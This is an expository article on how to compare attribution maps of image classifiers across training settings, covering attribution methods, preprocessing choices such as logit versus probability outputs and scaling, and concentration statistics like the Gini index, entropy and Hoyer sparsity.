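# Comparing attribution maps across training settings: summary statistics and how explanation quality is validated over a dataset

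## From looking at single maps to measuring many

An attribution map gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a score for how much it mattered to one of the model's outputs. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels or small square patches. For a language model, they are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The scores form a heatmap when laid over a photograph in colour, and many papers call this a saliency map. Researchers draw such maps to find out what a model relied on, for example whether a network that labels a photograph "dog" responded to the dog or to the lawn behind it.

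The map is $A(x; f)$, where $x$ is an input with $d$ features, $f$ is the trained model (more exactly, the number it outputs for one class), and $A$ is the attribution method, which turns $x$ and $f$ into $d$ scores. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) also treat a method as a function of model and input. They stress that the method involves choices of its own, such as what counts as the absence of a feature. So a map can change because the input, the model, or the method's configuration changed.

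A training setting is everything that determines how a model is produced: the data, the augmentation (such as random crops and flips), the objective, the length of training, any noise added for privacy, and any compression afterwards. To find out how a training setting affects the maps, a researcher has to hold $x$ and $A$ fixed and vary only $f$.

### How the common methods compute their scores

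The simplest method is the input gradient. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extends this idea to deep networks by approximating the class score $f$ near one image with a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. The map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest of the three channels' absolute values for a colour image. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. The method can miss features on which the prediction depends when the model saturates, because the gradient is close to zero where the output is locally flat.

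Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, chose a baseline input $x'$, for images typically a black one, and followed the straight line from it to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. They also depend on the baseline $x'$. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature receives ½; with the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first receives 0 and the second receives 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither set of scores is wrong.

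SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. The average is much less grainy than a single gradient map, but the user has to pick the noise level.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network, on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, which are coarse grids of activations, one per channel. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, the method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, averages it over the grid to get one weight per channel, takes the weighted sum of the channels, and keeps only the positive part. The heatmap has the low resolution of that layer, so software stretches it to the size of the image.

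Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it. The basic rule divides it according to how much each of those neurons contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

Occlusion needs no gradients. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey patch across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A region's score is the drop in that probability when the patch covers it.

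SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and treats the features as the players. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over all possible orders of adding features. An exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample. It must also substitute some value for each absent feature.

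LIME switches off random subsets of features and records the model's output for each altered input. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to inputs close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

These procedures measure somewhat different things, and in practice their results often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A comparison of training settings that used Grad-CAM for one model and LIME for the other would mostly measure the difference between those two methods.

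### What goes wrong when people compare by eye

Researchers usually compare two models with a figure. The researcher picks a handful of test images, runs one attribution method on both models, shows the heatmaps side by side and comments, for example, that the second model's maps are "cleaner" or "focus on the object". Such a figure can mislead in several ways, even when everyone involved is honest.

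The first problem is image selection, because a handful of images out of thousands can support almost any conclusion. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that the cherry-picking may be unintentional. A researcher who expects cleaner maps tends to see the clean ones as more typical. Choosing images at random helps, and Simonyan and colleagues showed maps for randomly selected test images, but a few random images still reveal little about how often a pattern occurs.

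Colour scales can hide real differences between heatmaps or create false ones. If the plotting code stretches each heatmap so that its own highest score gets the brightest colour, the colours no longer show how large the scores are. If the scores for an image run from 0 to 10 under one model and from 0 to 0.1 under the other, in the same spatial pattern, the two heatmaps will look identical. A single extreme pixel can also make a map look sparser than an otherwise identical one, because it pushes all the other pixels towards the dark end of the scale.

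Maps also seem to convince viewers too easily that they understand the model. People find edges salient, and gradient-based methods emphasise edges, so a map that traces an object's outline looks right whether or not it has anything to do with the model. Leavitt and Morcos support this point with experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, in which some methods gave nearly the same maps after the experimenters randomised the network's weights. They also cite two studies of whether maps help people predict what a model will do. The maps brought no improvement in one study, where the task was answering questions about images, and only a weak improvement in the other.

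In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) measured how much the field has relied on this kind of evidence. They searched the titles of papers at twelve large computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret", then narrowed the results to 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. Some 58% contained a quantitative evaluation and 22% a study with human participants; a paper could do both. Less than a quarter of the user studies, about 16 papers, recruited domain experts.

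Evaluation practice improved over the period, as the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell. An earlier review of 190 studies had found any evaluation beyond toy examples in only 21%. The survey covers papers that propose new methods, though, rather than papers that compare training settings, so it describes the wider field. The 58% also includes many narrow evaluations. Nauta and colleagues sort evaluations by twelve properties that a good explanation might have, and 73 of the papers with a quantitative evaluation measured exactly one. Often it was coherence, which they define as agreement with what people already believe. A researcher who computes the overlap between heatmaps and hand-drawn object outlines measures how well the heatmaps match what viewers expect, without checking them against the model.

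Leavitt and Morcos ask for falsifiable hypotheses as well as numbers. They argue that interpretability research relies on two assumptions that researchers too rarely test: that the method represents something real about the model, and that the examples shown represent the general pattern. They want each hypothesis to specify an outcome that would refute it and a baseline for comparison. They regard intuition as the source of hypotheses and concede that not every method lends itself to quantification. But they think a hypothesis that can't be quantified may also be impossible to refute.

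Their worked example concerns single neurons, but it applies easily to attribution maps. "Augmentation gives better maps" is not a usable hypothesis, because no result would count against it. A falsifiable version might be that, on a fixed set of test images, the model trained with augmentation places a larger share of its attribution inside the object than the model trained without it, and that this gap exceeds the one between two models that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The demand for falsifiable hypotheses remains relevant to later work. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) credits newer causal and mechanistic approaches with weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses, but still finds structural obstacles to meeting the full standard.

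### AggAtt, a step between pictures and numbers

Unlike pictures, a dataset average hides where the scores lie and how the worst cases look. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduces a compromise called AggAtt, which builds pictures from a whole dataset.

They arranged images in two-by-two grids. In the basic version, all four images come from different classes, and the network classifies each one individually with a confidence of at least 0.99. They then computed a map for the class of the top-left image and gave it a localisation score, which is the positive attribution inside that image's cell divided by the positive attribution in the whole grid. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores ¼. They sorted all the maps by this score and divided the ranking into six bins, with cuts at 2, 5, 50, 95 and 98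 per cent. They then averaged the maps in each bin pixel by pixel and printed the six averages in a row from best to worst.

The bins are narrow at both ends because Rao and colleagues had noticed that methods behave consistently over most inputs and deviate in the tails, which is where a hand-picked example is likely to come from. The averaging depends on the grid, where the target always sits in the top-left corner, so attribution in the wrong place accumulates visibly. Ordinary photographs, with objects in all positions, would average to a blur. The six pictures were consistent with the numerical scores, and they also showed that every method, including those with good typical maps, did badly on some inputs.

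Rao and colleagues used AggAtt to compare attribution methods on a given network, and using it to compare two training settings requires adjustments. AggAtt ranks each model's maps separately, so the best bin for one model may hold different images from the best bin for the other. The confidence filter also depends on the model, so a fair comparison would keep only images that both models classify confidently. The score used for sorting can also misjudge a map. If a grid contains two dogs of different breeds, features of the lower dog can raise the network's output for the upper dog's breed. A map that marks both dogs then lands in a poor bin, even though it may describe the network accurately.

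### Changed, better, or correct

The two dogs show that "better" is ambiguous. Someone comparing maps across training settings may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the other two.

Comparing attribution maps across training settings can address three questions. The first is whether the maps changed. A measure of similarity between $A(x; f_1)$ and $A(x; f_2)$, the two maps for the same input, can answer this without any view about what a good map looks like. The second is whether the maps have some desired property, such as being concentrated on few pixels or being plausible, which means that they look right to a person or match a human annotation. The third is how correct, or faithful, the maps are, meaning how well they reflect what the model's output depended on. Nauta and colleagues likewise list correctness, coherence and compactness as separate properties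 and warn against conflating correctness with coherence.

An edge detector used as an attribution method returns the same map for a given image, whatever the model. That map is fairly concentrated and often plausible, even though it contains no information about any model.

Faithfulness and plausibility are easiest to confuse when a map looks wrong. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cows by the pasture, because nearly all the cows in its training photographs stood on grass. A faithful method will highlight the grass. A viewer may well blame the method for the absurd heatmap, but the fault lies with the model or its training data. Nauta and colleagues credit Gilpin and colleagues with the general point that an unreasonable-looking explanation can come from an error in the model's reasoning or in the procedure that produced the explanation, and that inspection by eye cannot separate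 the two. An unfaithful method that traces outlines will highlight the cow's outline for the same defective classifier. This case is more dangerous because the map looks right, so nobody investigates it.

This matters more when comparing training settings than when comparing methods, because the model is what varies. If a developer adds photographs of cows on beaches and in barns, retrains, and finds that the heatmaps have moved from the grass to the animal, the classifier has probably improved. The earlier maps may have been just as faithful. If the heatmaps are on the animal both before and after retraining, the classifier may have been sound from the start, or the method may fail to detect the difference. More heatmaps of the same kind will not distinguish between these two explanations.

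## Preparing maps from different models for comparison

Researchers usually process an attribution method's raw scores in several steps before computing any statistic. Each step can create or remove a difference between two models' maps. Running the same code on both models is necessary but not sufficient for a fair comparison, because the same step can affect the two models' maps differently.

### Which output the map explains

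A classifier first computes one unbounded score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ that sum to 1. A map can explain either the logit or the probability of a class, and the choice matters a great deal when comparing models.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed why. Take a model and add the same function $g(x)$ to each of its logits. The probabilities stay exactly as they were, because the new factor cancels:

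$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = p_i(x)$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient to $\nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$. Suppose $g(x) = 50x_1$, where $x_1$ is the brightness of the top-left pixel. Each logit gradient then has an extra 50 at that pixel, even though the model gives every image the same probabilities as before. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM, using an added term that depends on one corner of the network's last pooling layer. Heatmaps meant to locate a soccer ball were strongly distorted when computed from the logits but unchanged when computed from the probabilities.

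This problem can arise even without tampering. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it does not determine $g$, and two training settings may produce different versions of it. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret $e^{f_i(x)}$ as an unnormalised density of images of class $i$, which would mean that logit gradients partly describe what the model treats as a typical image. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with an extra loss term that brought this implicit density closer to the real data. They trained another with a term that did the opposite. The maps became more structured in the first network and noisier in the second. Accuracy also fell, from 78.0% to 72.2% in the first and 74.9% in the second, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of $g$. They advise avoiding logit gradients for interpretation if possible.

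Explaining the probability removes $g$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(\nabla f_c - \nabla f_k)$$

and $\nabla g$ drops out of each difference. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for whole Grad-CAM heatmaps, before the method discards their negative part. The drawback is that the gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. With two classes, the factor in front of the difference is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 0.999. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the gradient of the loss, $-\log p_c$, also approaches zero for confident predictions, so that noise from training can easily dominate it. A training setting that only makes a model more confident could therefore make its maps noisier.

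Taking the logarithm of the probability changes the maps little. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports preliminary trials in which, with few exceptions, the maps were not noticeably different from those for the plain probability. For a simple gradient, the two maps differ only by a constant factor, because $\nabla \log p_c = \nabla p_c / p_c$ and $p_c$ is the same for every pixel. Another option is to explain $f_c$ minus the average of all the logits. This also cancels $g$ and does not vanish at high confidence, but it gives implausible rival classes as much weight as plausible ones.

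Gradients can be unreliable whichever of these outputs is used. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a small, rapid ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change the gradient by an amount proportional to $m\epsilon$, which is large when $m$ is large enough. Occlusion is less affected because it measures the difference between two output values, which the ripple can change by at most $2\epsilon$.

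The researcher also has to choose which class the maps explain. If each map explains the class that its own model predicted, one may explain "dog" and the other "wolf", so a difference between them is unsurprising. Explaining the true class for both models avoids this mismatch, but for a misclassified image the map then shows the evidence for a class that the model did not predict. A third choice is a reference class, such as the uncompressed model's prediction. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether the compressed model still uses the same evidence for that class.

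### Sign and colour channels

Many methods return both positive and negative scores. In an Integrated Gradients map, a positive score means the pixel raised the output relative to the baseline, and a negative score means it lowered it. Taking absolute values discards this distinction. If three pixels have scores $(3, -3, 1)$ for one model and $(-3, 3, 1)$ for another, the absolute maps are identical, but the rank correlation of the signed maps is $-1$.

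*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark across convolutional networks and vision transformers, takes absolute values of all its maps because gradient methods produce signed scores and the Grad-CAM family does not. This makes all the scores non-negative, but evidence against a class then counts as much as evidence for it. The choice between absolute and signed scores can determine whether a method passes a test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Integrated Gradients failed the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues when the testers used absolute scores, but passed when others repeated it with signed ones.

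The best way to prepare a map also depends on the data. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compares ways of preparing maps for heart recordings and finds that absolute values worked best for maps of the standard 12-lead recording. When the researchers projected those maps onto a three-dimensional reconstruction of the heart's activity, absolute values lowered the rank correlation, one measure of alignment, to −0.07. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) counts both this kind of post-processing and the choice of explained output as confounders that a fair benchmark has to control.

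Colour images raise a similar question, because a gradient has three values per pixel. Suppose one pixel has channel scores $(4, -4, 0)$ and another has $(1, 1, 1)$. The mean ranks the second pixel higher (1 against 0), but the largest absolute value ranks the first higher (4 against 1). *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) proposes the variance across channels, which gives the second pixel exactly 0, and recommends it because it yields sparser maps. Sparsity that comes from the formula for combining channels is not evidence about the model, but it doesn't harm a comparison if the same formula is used for both models. For Integrated Gradients, the signed sum preserves completeness, so the pixel scores still add up to the change in the output.

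### Scaling and clipping

Raw scores can differ in size for reasons unrelated to where the important pixels are. For instance, doubling every logit doubles every logit gradient without changing the ranking of the classes. Researchers therefore scale the maps, often by dividing each map by its highest absolute score. This can hide agreement between models. If models A and B have the same scores on the first four of five pixels, but B has an extreme score on the fifth, the division shrinks B's first four scores more than A's.

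| Preparation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 |
| Divided by the maximum | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 1 |
| Divided by the total | 0.07, 0.13, 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.91 |
| Clipped at 4, then divided by 4 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1, 1 |

Dividing each map by its maximum makes the maps differ on the four pixels where the raw scores were equal, and gives them the same score on the fifth, where the raw scores differed. Clipping lowers every score above a chosen percentile to the value at that percentile, here the fourth of the five sorted scores. This makes the maps agree again on the first four pixels but also removes the real difference in the fifth. Removing it is useful if the extreme score is an artefact, but misleading if model B really depends on that one pixel. In an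 image of 224 by 224 pixels, clipping at the 99th percentile changes about 500 of the 50,176 scores.

The five-pixel example exaggerates the problem with dividing by the total. In a full-sized map with the same mix of scores as model A's, raising a single pixel from 5 to 100 would change the total by less than 0.1%, but the maximum would still grow twentyfold. Binder and colleagues explain that for some distributions, such as the normal, the largest value in a sample keeps growing as the sample grows, so dividing by it adds variance to the differences between maps. They consider dividing by the maximum suitable for display but not for measuring distances across models. Instead, they divide by the square root of the mean squared score. They prefer this to the standard deviation because it measures distance from zero, which means "no contribution", rather than from the map's mean, which has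 no particular meaning.

*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) notes that min-max scaling, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, depends on just two pixels. It also moves the zero point of signed scores. A score of 0, meaning no contribution, becomes 0.25 in a map that runs from −1 to 3 and 0.75 in a map that runs from −3 to 1.

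The divisor can be computed for each map separately or for a whole set of maps. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends the 99th percentile over the whole set, so that an image with weak attributions still has low values relative to the others. Using the same divisor for two models also preserves any overall difference in the size of their attributions, including one that comes only from larger logits. The choice of divisor doesn't affect statistics that use only the order of the pixels, as long as the divisor is positive. Clipping does affect them, because it creates ties.

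### Resolution

Grad-CAM's coarse grid typically has 7 by 7 values, so the 50,176 scores in the stretched heatmap contain only 49 independent values. If the two models have grids of different sizes, their stretched maps will differ in smoothness for that reason alone. Pooling the finer map down to the coarser grid makes the comparison fairer.

The order in which the code pools scores and takes absolute values changes the result. Four neighbouring pixels with scores $1, -1, 1, -1$ pool to 0 if the code sums before taking the absolute value, and to 4 if it does the reverse. Summing first treats the fluctuation as noise, while taking absolute values first treats it as importance. A noisy gradient map can also look scattered at the pixel level but well concentrated at the patch level, which is a reason to measure concentration at several resolutions.

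### The method's own settings

Most attribution methods have settings that the user is largely free to choose. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much these settings affect the maps. They used two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the pixels. They tested 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four models classified correctly. For each photograph, they computed a reference map, changed one setting, computed the map again and compared the two with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. The table gives the averages. Meaningful Perturbation, the method in the last row, searches for a small region that, when blurred, destroys the prediction.

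| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet | Robust ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of noisy copies (50 against 100 to 800) | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion, patch size (53 pixels against 52 and 54) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion, patch size (29 pixels against 5 to 53) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
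| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

In the LIME row, two maps of the same photograph and the same ResNet had an average SSIM of 0.56 when only the method's seed changed. An SSIM of 0.56 between LIME maps from two different models would therefore not be evidence that the models differ.

Stability also depended on how the model was trained. The robust version produced more stable maps in every comparison except ResNet with widely varying patch sizes. With Meaningful Perturbation, a larger blur radius made ResNet's maps more scattered and the robust ResNet's maps smoother, so the apparent gap between the two training settings depended on an arbitrary choice of radius. Bansal and colleagues add that average accuracy scores over the dataset did not reflect this sensitivity.

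They also warn that denoising can make maps from different models look alike. The plain gradients of ResNet and robust ResNet had an SSIM of 0.239. When they replaced ResNet's gradient with Guided Backpropagation, a variant that lets only positive signals flow backwards, the SSIM rose to 0.377. But they changed the method for only one model, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when both maps are denoised the same way.

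The critical setting for Integrated Gradients is the baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) studies medical images in which low values can be a sign of disease. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, for example, low pressure can mean that normal contractions are absent. An all-zero baseline then nearly matches the diseased region, and because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, the scores almost vanish where they should be largest. Geiger and colleagues instead use a generated healthy version of each image as the baseline. One of their two generators relies on feedback from the classifier, so two classifiers would get different baselines for the same patient. The other works without the classifier and could supply the same baseline for both, which makes it the better choice for comparing training settings.

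### Keeping only inputs with equal predictions

Many comparisons drop the inputs on which the models disagree. In *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, Manna and Sett (2024) studied whether maps from a chest X-ray model trained with privacy noise could replace those from the ordinary model. Their Privacy Invariance Score measures the similarity between the two maps of an image, and they define it only for images on which both models make the same prediction. The restriction is sound because a map explains a particular prediction, and the reasons for two different predictions ought to differ. Without it, a low similarity could just reflect lower accuracy.

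The restriction removes the inputs on which the change in training made the most difference. The sample can't be used to study why a private model misses cases that the ordinary one catches, because it contains none of those cases. The remaining inputs also tend to be easy. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the robust GoogLeNet classified only 50.9% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, so requiring all four models to be right ruled out at least 49% of them. Models that agree on a label can also still differ greatly in confidence, such as 0.51 against 0.99.

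When more than two models are compared, keeping only the images on which each model agrees with the original can reverse their ranking. Suppose model B agrees with the original on 900 of 1,000 images, with an average map similarity of 0.80 on 600 easy images and 0.50 on the other 300. Its overall average is 0.70. Model C agrees only on the 600 easy images and averages 0.75 there. C therefore scores higher than B, even though B's maps are closer to the original's on those same 600 images. Using only the images on which all the models agree prevents this reversal but makes the sample even easier. Reporting the share of images kept helps, as does analysing the disagreements separately with one fixed class for all the models.

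### What a study has to report

To repeat a comparison, a reader needs every step from the model's output to the final number, in the order the code runs them. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) does this well for its processing steps: taking absolute values, smoothing with a 4-millimetre kernel, dividing by the 99th percentile, and applying a cutoff at that percentile. It also gives the reason for each step. Smoothing, for example, softens the penalty for scores that fall just outside the target region.

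The explained output and the class need to be specified before those steps. These are easy to leave ambiguous. For example, Bansal and colleagues define the gradient map on the probability in their main text and on the logit in their supplement. The method's settings come next, including the layer for Grad-CAM, the baseline for Integrated Gradients, the fill-in colour for occlusion, and the seed and number of samples for any method that draws at random. The description of the processing needs to include the rule for combining channels, the treatment of signs, the grid and the kind of pooling, the divisor, and whether the divisor comes from one map, one model or all the models together.

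The report should also give the rule for selecting inputs and the number of inputs that met it for each pair of models. Papers easily omit how they treat empty maps. Grad-CAM discards negative values and can return a map of zeros, which division cannot rescale. If the code silently skips such maps, and one training setting produces more of them than the other, the two averages no longer cover the same images.

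## Statistics that describe one map

A concentration statistic is a single number that measures how unevenly a prepared map distributes its scores. To compare training settings, researchers compute it for every test image under each model and compare the averages. Papers usually call this unevenness "sparsity". They also use that word for networks with most of their weights pruned, but a map can be sparse or diffuse whether or not the network was pruned.

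### Five formulas and a small example

Let $a_1, \dots, a_d$ be the absolute values of a map's scores, with at least one of them above zero, and let $\lVert a \rVert_1$ be their sum.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, sort the scores from smallest to largest, $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(d)}$, and compute

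$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{a_{(k)}}{\lVert a \rVert_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

The last factor is close to 1 for the smallest scores and close to 0 for the largest. The index is therefore 0 when all scores are equal, and it grows as the total is concentrated in fewer features. Its maximum is $1 - 1/d$, reached when a single feature holds the whole total, although papers often give the range as 0 to 1. The maximum is 0.8 for five features and 0.99998 for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so the difference matters only on coarse grids.

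Shannon entropy treats each feature's share of the total, $p_i = a_i / \lVert a \rVert_1$, as a probability:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy increases as attribution spreads more evenly across features, while the Gini index decreases. It is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and $\log d$ when all $d$ features have equal scores. With base 2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and $2^H$ is the number of equally scored features that would give the same entropy. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026) uses natural logarithms, so the maximum for 224 by 224 pixels is 10.82 instead of the 15.61 bits given by base 2.

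Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the scores with their Euclidean length, $\lVert a \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum a_i^2}$. In the form that Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, use, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert a \rVert_1 / \lVert a \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

The ratio $\lVert a \rVert_1 / \lVert a \rVert_2$ equals $\sqrt{d}$ for an even map and 1 for a map with one non-zero score, so the index runs from 0 to 1.

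Papers often report two simpler statistics alongside these. Thresholded sparsity is the share of scores below a fixed cutoff and ranges from 0 to 1. The L1 norm, $\lVert a \rVert_1$, has no upper limit.

For example, a map with the five scores 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0 has a total of 15. To compute the Gini index, the sorted scores 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 are multiplied by 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The products sum to 3.7, so the index is $1 - 2 \times 3.7/15 \approx 0.51$. The scores' shares of the total are 53%, 27%, 13%, 7% and 0%. Their entropy is about 1.64 bits out of a possible 2.32, the same as for an even map over about 3.1 pixels. The Euclidean length is $\sqrt{85} \approx 9.22$, so Hoyer sparsity is $(2.24 - 1.63)/(2.24 - 1) \approx 0.49$. The table compares this map with an even map and a one-pixel map that have the same total.

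| Statistic | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | (8, 4, 2, 1, 0) | (15, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Ignores overall scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0 | 0.51 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.32 | 1.64 | 0 | Yes |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0 | 0.49 | 1 | Yes |
| Share of scores below 2.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | No |
| L1 norm | 15 | 15 | 15 | No |

The L1 norm is the same for all three maps, so by itself it does not measure concentration. Thresholded sparsity depends on both concentration and scale. If every score in the middle map grows tenfold, the share below 2.5 falls from 0.60 to 0.20, although the heatmap looks the same. Larger logits alone can therefore change thresholded sparsity.

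Multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change the Gini index, entropy or Hoyer sparsity, but adding a constant does. Adding 1 to every score in the example lowers its Gini index from 0.51 to 0.38. Researchers should therefore compute these statistics from the absolute scores before any min-max scaling, which shifts the scores by subtracting the minimum.

Some of these statistics also depend on the map's resolution. If a Grad-CAM map has one active cell on a 7 by 7 grid, and software stretches it to 224 by 224 by copying each cell, the active cell becomes 1,024 pixels. The Gini index stays at 0.98, but Hoyer sparsity drops from 1 to 0.86 and entropy rises from 0 to 10 bits.

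None of the five statistics depends on where the scores lie. The mirror image of the example, (0, 1, 2, 4, 8), has the same Gini index, entropy and Hoyer sparsity as the original. If the object occupies the first two pixels, 80% of the attribution falls on the object in the original map and 7% in the mirror image. Detecting this difference requires comparing the two maps feature by feature, for instance with rank correlation or top-k overlap.

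### When the statistics disagree

The Gini index, entropy and Hoyer sparsity rank the most even and most concentrated maps the same way, but they can rank the maps in between differently. For example, their rankings can differ for two maps of a 100-pixel image. The first map spreads its attribution evenly over 50 pixels and gives the other 50 nothing. The second puts 40% on a single pixel and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining 99.

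| Statistic | Even over 50 pixels | 40% on one pixel | More concentrated map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.50 | 0.39 | Even over 50 pixels |
| Entropy (bits, maximum 6.64) | 5.64 | 4.95 | 40% on one pixel |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.33 | 0.84 | 40% on one pixel |

The Gini index is higher when much of the image is empty, while Hoyer sparsity squares the scores and so depends mostly on the peak. The difference becomes large in full-sized maps with a faint background. Suppose 500 pixels of a 224-by-224 map have a score of 1 and all the others have a score of 0.01. A viewer would hardly notice the background, but it contains half of the total attribution. Compared with a background of exactly zero, it lowers the Gini index from 0.99 to 0.49, but Hoyer sparsity only from 0.90 to 0.81.

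A map of pure noise, with no structure, can have a Gini index of around one half. If each pixel's score is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, a large map has a Gini index of about 0.41 and a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.20. If the scores are drawn from the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution instead, the Gini index is 0.50.

The disagreement between the Gini index and entropy appears on real networks in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026), which compares several relatives of Integrated Gradients on six image classifiers. Two of these methods, IDGI and the paper's own ERIG, follow the path from the baseline to the image and, at each step, divide the change in the model's output among the pixels. IDGI divides it in proportion to the squared gradient, while ERIG passes the squared gradients through a softmax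 whose temperature setting keeps the division closer to even. IDGI had a higher Gini index than ERIG on all six classifiers, which indicates more concentrated maps, but ERIG had lower entropy on all six, which also indicates more concentrated maps. IDGI's Gini index was the highest of any method on five of the classifiers. On the 101-layer ResNet, for example, the Gini index was 0.835 for IDGI and 0.747 for ERIG, and entropy was 0.891 for IDGI and 0.875 for ERIG.

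Some of this disagreement may arise because the maps were prepared differently for each statistic. Ordinary Integrated Gradients on the same network had an entropy of 0.998 and a Gini index of 0.70. If those entropies are fractions of the maximum, 0.998 means an almost flat map, whose Gini index could not exceed about 0.2, so the two values must have come from differently prepared maps. But the 100-pixel example shows that the two statistics can conflict even on identical maps. If a paper reports only one, readers cannot tell whether the other would have reversed its conclusion.

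### Adversarial training

Most of the evidence that training affects concentration concerns adversarial training, which alters each training image to raise the model's loss as much as possible within a small limit, then trains the model on the altered image. The usual limit, an $\ell_\infty$ bound, allows each pixel to change by at most $\epsilon$. This training is meant to make the model robust to such attacks, and its objective includes no term for explanations.

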